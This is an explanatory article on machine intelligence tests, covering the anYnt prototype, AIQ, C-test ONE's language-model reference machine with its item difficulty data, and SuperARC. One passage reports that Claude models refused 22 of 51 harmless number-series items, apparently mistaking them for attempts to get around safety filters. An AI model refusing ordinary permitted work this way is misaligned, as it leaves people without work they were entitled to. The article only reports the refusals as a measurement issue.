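*The ANYNT Project Intelligence Test Λone*, by Insa-Cabrera, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, describes a simpler prototype that the anYnt project built. The agent moves between cells connected by arrows in an irregular pattern. Two objects, Good and Evil, also move by repeating a sequence of actions. The agent is rewarded for sharing a cell with Good and penalised for sharing one with Evil, so it does best if it works out where Good will go next. Human subjects see the two objects as neutral symbols on a screen.

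The team first tested Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps a table of the reward to expect from each action in each situation. Insa Cabrera (2011), in *Análisis de primeros prototipos de tests de inteligencia universales*, ran it for 10,000 steps in each of 300 random environments with three, six or nine cells. He estimated their complexity by compressing a description of the cells and of the objects' movements. Q-learning's average reward fell as complexity rose, while the scores of a random agent and of one that followed Good hardly changed. This supports the complexity scale for one algorithm, though a larger table also takes longer to fill.

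*Comparing humans and AI agents* (Insa-Cabrera, Dowe, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, 2011) then compared Q-learning with people. Both faced the same seven environments, which had three to nine cells and lasted 20 to 80 steps each. The 350 steps in total were meant to take a person about 20 minutes. Insa-Cabrera had chosen Q-learning's settings by trying 400 combinations in 1,000 sessions each, whereas each person took the test once.

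The results did not show the expected difference between people and the algorithm. The team attributed this partly to the environments, which were simple enough for Q-learning's table to cover and contained no noise and no other agents that reacted to the subject. It also pointed out that each exercise was independent, so people could not use what they had learned in one to do better in the next. The exercises may also have been too short for people or Q-learning to learn much. In the longer experiments, Q-learning needed many steps to overtake the agent that followed Good.

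The team concluded that the test missed some components of intelligence. That is plausible, since Q-learning, which uses a simple table of rewards, scored about as well as people. But the conclusion assumes that people are more intelligent than Q-learning, so the team was checking the test against the human ranking that the theory was supposed to do without. The prototype also didn't adapt to the subject, so the trial did not test the anytime procedure.

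### Sampling environments with AIQ

Shane Legg and Joel Veness took a more direct approach with the algorithmic intelligence quotient (AIQ). They generate random strings of bits, run them as programs and test the agent in the resulting environments. Short programs come up more often, so a plain average of the agent's scores approximates the weighted sum. AIQ doesn't require calculating K, so it avoids the long search through programs that the C-test requires. But Legg and Veness know the length of only one program for each environment, and it may not be the shortest.

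Hernández-Orallo replied in 2014 that he would rather put effort into grading a few informative tasks than make the agent work through thousands of useless ones. AIQ is better for estimating universal intelligence as Legg and Hutter defined it, because its sampling reproduces their weights. But it does not show which levels of difficulty an agent can handle, and its average still depends on the machine that runs the random programs.

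## Can a C-test score tell us how intelligent a machine is?

A short program that only solves puzzles can score slightly higher than people on the C-test. Pritika Sanghi, an undergraduate, wrote one with David Dowe in 2003, using about 960 lines of code and a quarter of a semester's work. It checked each series for a few familiar patterns, such as arithmetic progressions, squares and Fibonacci numbers. In *IQ tests are not for machines, yet* (2012), Dowe and Hernández-Orallo report that it exceeded the human average of 100 on some IQ tests, solved some of the harder C-test items and did slightly better than people on the C-test overall. They call this a "fatal torpedo" for the plan to measure machines with such tests. Claes Strannegård and colleagues later built a solver for the number series in IQ tests that looked only for patterns simple enough for a person to work out.

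Such programs do well because their programmers have already done most of the search. Kt reflects how much work a blind search would take, but if a programmer has built in a list of likely patterns, a series with a high Kt may match one of the first patterns on it. A programmer could even write a program that solves the hardest items and fails the easiest. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo point out that skill at continuing series correlates with general ability in humans but need not in machines.

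Hernández-Orallo's answer was to test several abilities separately. In 2000, before Sanghi wrote her program, he had suggested that tests of other abilities could be derived from the same theory. Her program would do well on the series test in such a battery and fail most of the others, but a bundle of narrow programs, one for each test, could still pass. If examiners then keep only the questions that current machines fail, they end up with something like a CAPTCHA, the distorted-letter puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. A battery describes a machine's abilities better than a single test does, but each test in it still needs items too varied to be solved with a short list of patterns.

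### A language model as the reference machine

The original reference machine allowed little variety in test items because it had no stored facts. A person can easily continue the series "Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday", but that machine could only produce it by printing the names from a list, and a series produced that way isn't an acceptable item. The choice of machine was also arbitrary.

In C-test ONE, Hernández-Orallo instead uses a language model as the reference machine, mainly Qwen3-14B, a small open model from Alibaba. A program is a description in ordinary English, such as "the kings and queens of England", and the model runs it by writing out the sequence, after some reasoning if necessary.

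Language models assign a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of one. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a description gives the probability of the whole description, and its length in bits is minus the base-2 logarithm of that probability. A description with a probability of one in 1,024 is therefore 10 bits long. Common phrases take fewer bits than unusual ones.

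An item's difficulty depends on how much help the model needs to continue the series. If t is the terms shown and s is the correct continuation,

Kt(s | t) = min { cost of p given t + log2(tokens used) : the model outputs s from t and p }.

Here p is a hint. It adds few bits if the shown terms already suggest it, and none if the model needs no hint. The second part counts every token the model writes, including its reasoning, so 1,024 tokens add 10 bits and a million add about 20.

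Gemini 3.6 Flash, a fast Google model, writes the items. It receives a theme, such as chess openings, and a target number of facts to recall and operations to perform on them. Each rule must then pass three filters.

The first is validation. Gemini runs the rule several times from scratch, and most of the runs must produce the same sequence.

The second filter checks that the item is unquestionable. Gemini generates shorter wordings of the rule, along with rival rules that fit the shown terms but continue differently. Qwen3-14B calculates the length of each in bits. The item fails if any rival is at most 20.6 bits longer than the shortest correct wording, because the shortest exception clause takes 20.6 bits. The procedure then tries again with more terms shown. Qwen3-14B calculates the lengths without using the shown terms, because otherwise "repeat the above" would take almost no bits and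 every item would fail.

The third is certification, in which Qwen3-14B sees the opening terms with various hints and must produce up to 20 more. The smallest hint that works determines the item's difficulty. If none works, the item remains uncertified.

### One item from start to finish

One rule takes terms in turn from Michelin star tiers, basic tastes and days of the week. The sequence begins 1 star, sweet, monday, 2 stars, sour, tuesday. The simplest correct wording of the rule has a complexity of 131.5 bits, so any rival of up to 152.1 bits disqualifies the item. When only five terms are shown, a program that repeats them has a complexity of 138.9 bits, so the item is disqualified. With 13 terms, the simplest rival has a complexity of 165 bits, and the item passes.

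Those 13 terms include sweet, sour, salty and bitter, and the next term is umami. Without a hint, Qwen3-14B went back to sweet. The hint "basic tastes" takes 30.8 bits and led to the same mistake. The hint "5 basic tastes" takes 31.6 bits, and with it the model reached the correct answer after 1,184 tokens. The difficulty is therefore 31.6 + log₂ 1,184 = 41.8 bits.

Hernández-Orallo then showed the 13 terms, without a hint, to twelve other models. Each model had three attempts to give the next five terms, and an attempt succeeded only if all five terms were right. The models succeeded in 14 of the 36 attempts, and the most common wrong answer went back to sweet.

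That answer is easier to defend than you would think from the scoring, because a rule with "four basic tastes" also fits all 13 terms. Gemini proposed a four-taste rival, but its wording took at least 165 bits. A shorter one would just insert "four" into the best correct wording. For the item to stay unquestionable, that insertion would have to add more than 20.6 bits, as much as a word with a probability of about one in 1.6 million. In the successful hint, including the number 5 added only 0.8 bits, so the item probably has two defensible answers.

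### How well difficulty predicted success

Gemini wrote 151 items, of which 107 were valid. With Qwen3-14B as the reference machine, 71 of these were unquestionable and 51 were certified. Across the certified items, difficulty had a rank correlation of −0.79 with the twelve models' success rate.

| Difficulty (bits) | Items | Success, all twelve models | Success, six strongest |
|---|---|---|---|
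| 0–50 | 19 | 82% | 98% |
| 50–100 | 6 | 50% | 67% |
| 100–150 | 9 | 45% | 65% |
| 150–190 | 7 | 23% | 37% |
| Above 190 | 10 | 10% | 19% |

Hernández-Orallo defines a model's ability as the difficulty at which its fitted success rate is 50%. Gemini 3.8 Flash's ability is 143 bits. Among the ten models that also appear in Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, ability had a rank correlation of +0.76 with the index. This correlation is more relevant to machines than the 1998 correlation with human IQ. But stronger language models tend to be better at most things, so many other tests would rank them similarly.

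Sanghi's program would fail most of these items, which draw on themes from cooking to law. But a developer could still build a narrow solver by using Hernández-Orallo's published code to train a model on thousands of similar series.

The number of characters in Gemini's original rule is a much cruder measure than Kt, but it predicts success almost as well, with a correlation of −0.68. The hint part of Kt reaches −0.78 on its own, so counting tokens adds very little. Hernández-Orallo replies that a rule's length depends on how wordily someone writes it. He also finds that, in the harder half of the items, Kt predicts the success of the six strongest models better than length does, with a correlation of −0.48 against −0.31. A good measure is most useful on these harder items, but there are only about 25 of them, so the difference could be due to chance.

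Some failures were unrelated to finding the rule. Anthropic's Claude models refused at least once on 22 of the 51 items, perhaps because the odd strings resembled attempts to get around their safety filters. These items had a median difficulty of 176 bits, compared with 45 for the others. Hernández-Orallo therefore used versions that pass refused requests to another Anthropic model, and he counted remaining refusals and cut-off replies as failures. Leaving out these refusals and cut-off replies does not change the correlation of −0.79. But a substitute model supplied roughly two fifths of the answers credited to Claude Fable 5.1, so that model's score is for a mixture of models.

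### Can a weak model grade items for stronger ones?

Hernández-Orallo's most ambitious claim is that a weak model can grade items that are too hard for much stronger ones. The claim relies on the fact that following a rule is easier than discovering it. One item, rated at 303 bits, begins red 1, yellow 9, green 21, brown 71. The colours are snooker balls in order of value. The rule for the numbers multiplies the term's position by the ball's points, squares the result, adds up the digits, adds the position, reverses the digits, and halves the result if it is even. The fourth ball, brown, is worth four points, which gives 16, 256, 13, 17 and finally 71. Qwen3-14B could follow this rule when given it. The twelve models saw 60 terms and never found the right continuation in 36 attempts.

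So a weak model can confirm the answer to a question that stronger models fail. However, Gemini 3.6 Flash, which wrote the rules and the rivals, is not weak. It solved 54% of the unquestionable items, close to the 59% solved by the top scorer, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

The reference machine also has to be strong enough to follow the rules. Qwen3-8B, a smaller version, certified only 32 items because it often could not carry out the harder rules even when given them in full. The correlation between its difficulty figures and success is −0.53 across all twelve models, but only −0.27 for GPT-5.6 Sol, which solved most of those items.

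The difficulty figures are harder to confirm at the top of the scale. Hernández-Orallo estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate is below one third between 190 and 380 bits, a range he calls its "supra-intelligence window". Only ten certified items fall in this range. GPT-5.6 Sol was correct in 27% of its attempts at them and solved two of the ten on most attempts. The 95% interval for the share of items solved on most attempts runs from 3% to 56%, so its true success rate could be well above one third.

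Two of these ten items are probably rated too difficult, because Qwen3-14B needed descriptions that spelled out familiar lists, such as the days of the week. The six strongest models solved these two items in 78% and 61% of their attempts. Five other items, with difficulties from 192 to 303 bits, were never solved by any model. Until a model solves some of them, nobody can check whether the 303-bit items are harder than the 192-bit one.

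Errors in the answer key are also harder to detect on items that nobody solves. Hernández-Orallo found three certified items with a simpler reading than the intended one. One of them shows 1 mary, 2 had, 3 a, 4 little, 5 lamb and expects 6 mary, but the models continued the nursery rhyme. Without the three items, the correlation strengthens to −0.84. These items were noticeable partly because the models gave the same wrong answers. Three of the strongest models also gave the same wrong answer to the snooker item. That may be a shared mistake, but nobody answered the item correctly, so there is no correct response to compare it with. Hernández-Orallo suggests catching such cases in advance by treating the reference machine's own continuation, made without a hint, as a rival to the intended answer.

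### Does the choice of language model matter?

An item's difficulty still depends on the reference machine. One item spells each month's name backwards, keeps the first three letters and adds the month's number, giving yra1, yra2, hcr3, lir4, yam5. With Qwen3-14B as the reference machine, the difficulty was 50 bits, because the model could continue the series from the hint "Month names reversed". Qwen3-8B and Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning needed the whole rule, which raised the difficulty to 114 and 128 bits respectively.

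The ranking of the tested models was much more stable. The rankings of the twelve models from any two of the three reference machines had a correlation of at least 0.92. But abilities measured with Qwen3-8B were about 1.46 times those measured with Qwen3-14B.

The language models that write and grade the items also make the test culturally specific. The items are in English and mostly about Western subjects, including the British peerage, the books of the Protestant Bible and the order in which US states joined the union. A model trained mainly on other material could score lower without being worse at reasoning. One can build a battery for another culture by changing the models that write and grade the items, but someone would then have to work out how the two sets of scores compare.

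Hernández-Orallo includes knowledge on purpose, because he wants the test to cover both what psychologists call crystallised intelligence, which draws on what a person has learned, and fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about something new. Reasoning seems to matter more in these items. The number of operations Gemini was asked to include correlates with success at −0.60, compared with −0.16 for the number of facts to recall.

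### SuperARC's attempt to exclude knowledge

In *SuperARC* (2026), Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues take the opposite view of prior knowledge. They argue that understanding data means compressing it into a short model that can also predict what comes next. If the material is familiar, a language model can recall an answer without doing this. When they included sequences of ordinary integers, the models' scores rose, which they attribute to memorisation. They therefore based their main results on 100 short binary sequences.

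The task is to write a formula or program that reproduces each sequence. A genuine rule can earn full credit, a list of the positions of the 1s earns at most a tenth, and code that prints the sequence earns at most a hundredth. The score also depends on how much the answer compresses the sequence. The highest-scoring language model, ChatGPT-4.5, listed positions every time and scored 0.042 out of 1. Several others printed every sequence and scored about 0.008. ChatGPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro scored zero because all their answers were wrong. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues conclude that language models rely on patterns from their training data, that newer versions are often worse at this kind of inference, and that further progress requires symbolic methods.

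The scores of zero are hard to accept as a measure of reasoning alone, because code that prints a short string would have counted as correct, and these models can certainly write it. The prompt or the required answer format may have affected the scores as much as the models' reasoning did.

Hernández-Orallo criticizes SuperARC for using a fixed set of mostly binary sequences, for treating shared culture as contamination, and for not requiring items to be unquestionable. He is not surprised that models given such sequences mostly print them back. For a short string with no simple pattern, the shortest program may well be one that prints it, so the scoring can penalise the best available answer. The lack of an unquestionability rule matters less for the main score, where models only have to reproduce terms they have seen, than for a separate experiment in which forecasting models predicted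 the next digit. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues had already argued, about the fixed set, that examiners can easily generate new sequences of any complexity.

A specialised program still has an advantage when a test requires no cultural knowledge. The only perfect score in SuperARC belongs to the team's own method, CTM/BDM, which they present as an example of superintelligence. The method looks up short strings in a precomputed table of what small programs print and combines the results to explain longer ones. Like Sanghi's program, it starts with the patterns that the test is likely to contain.
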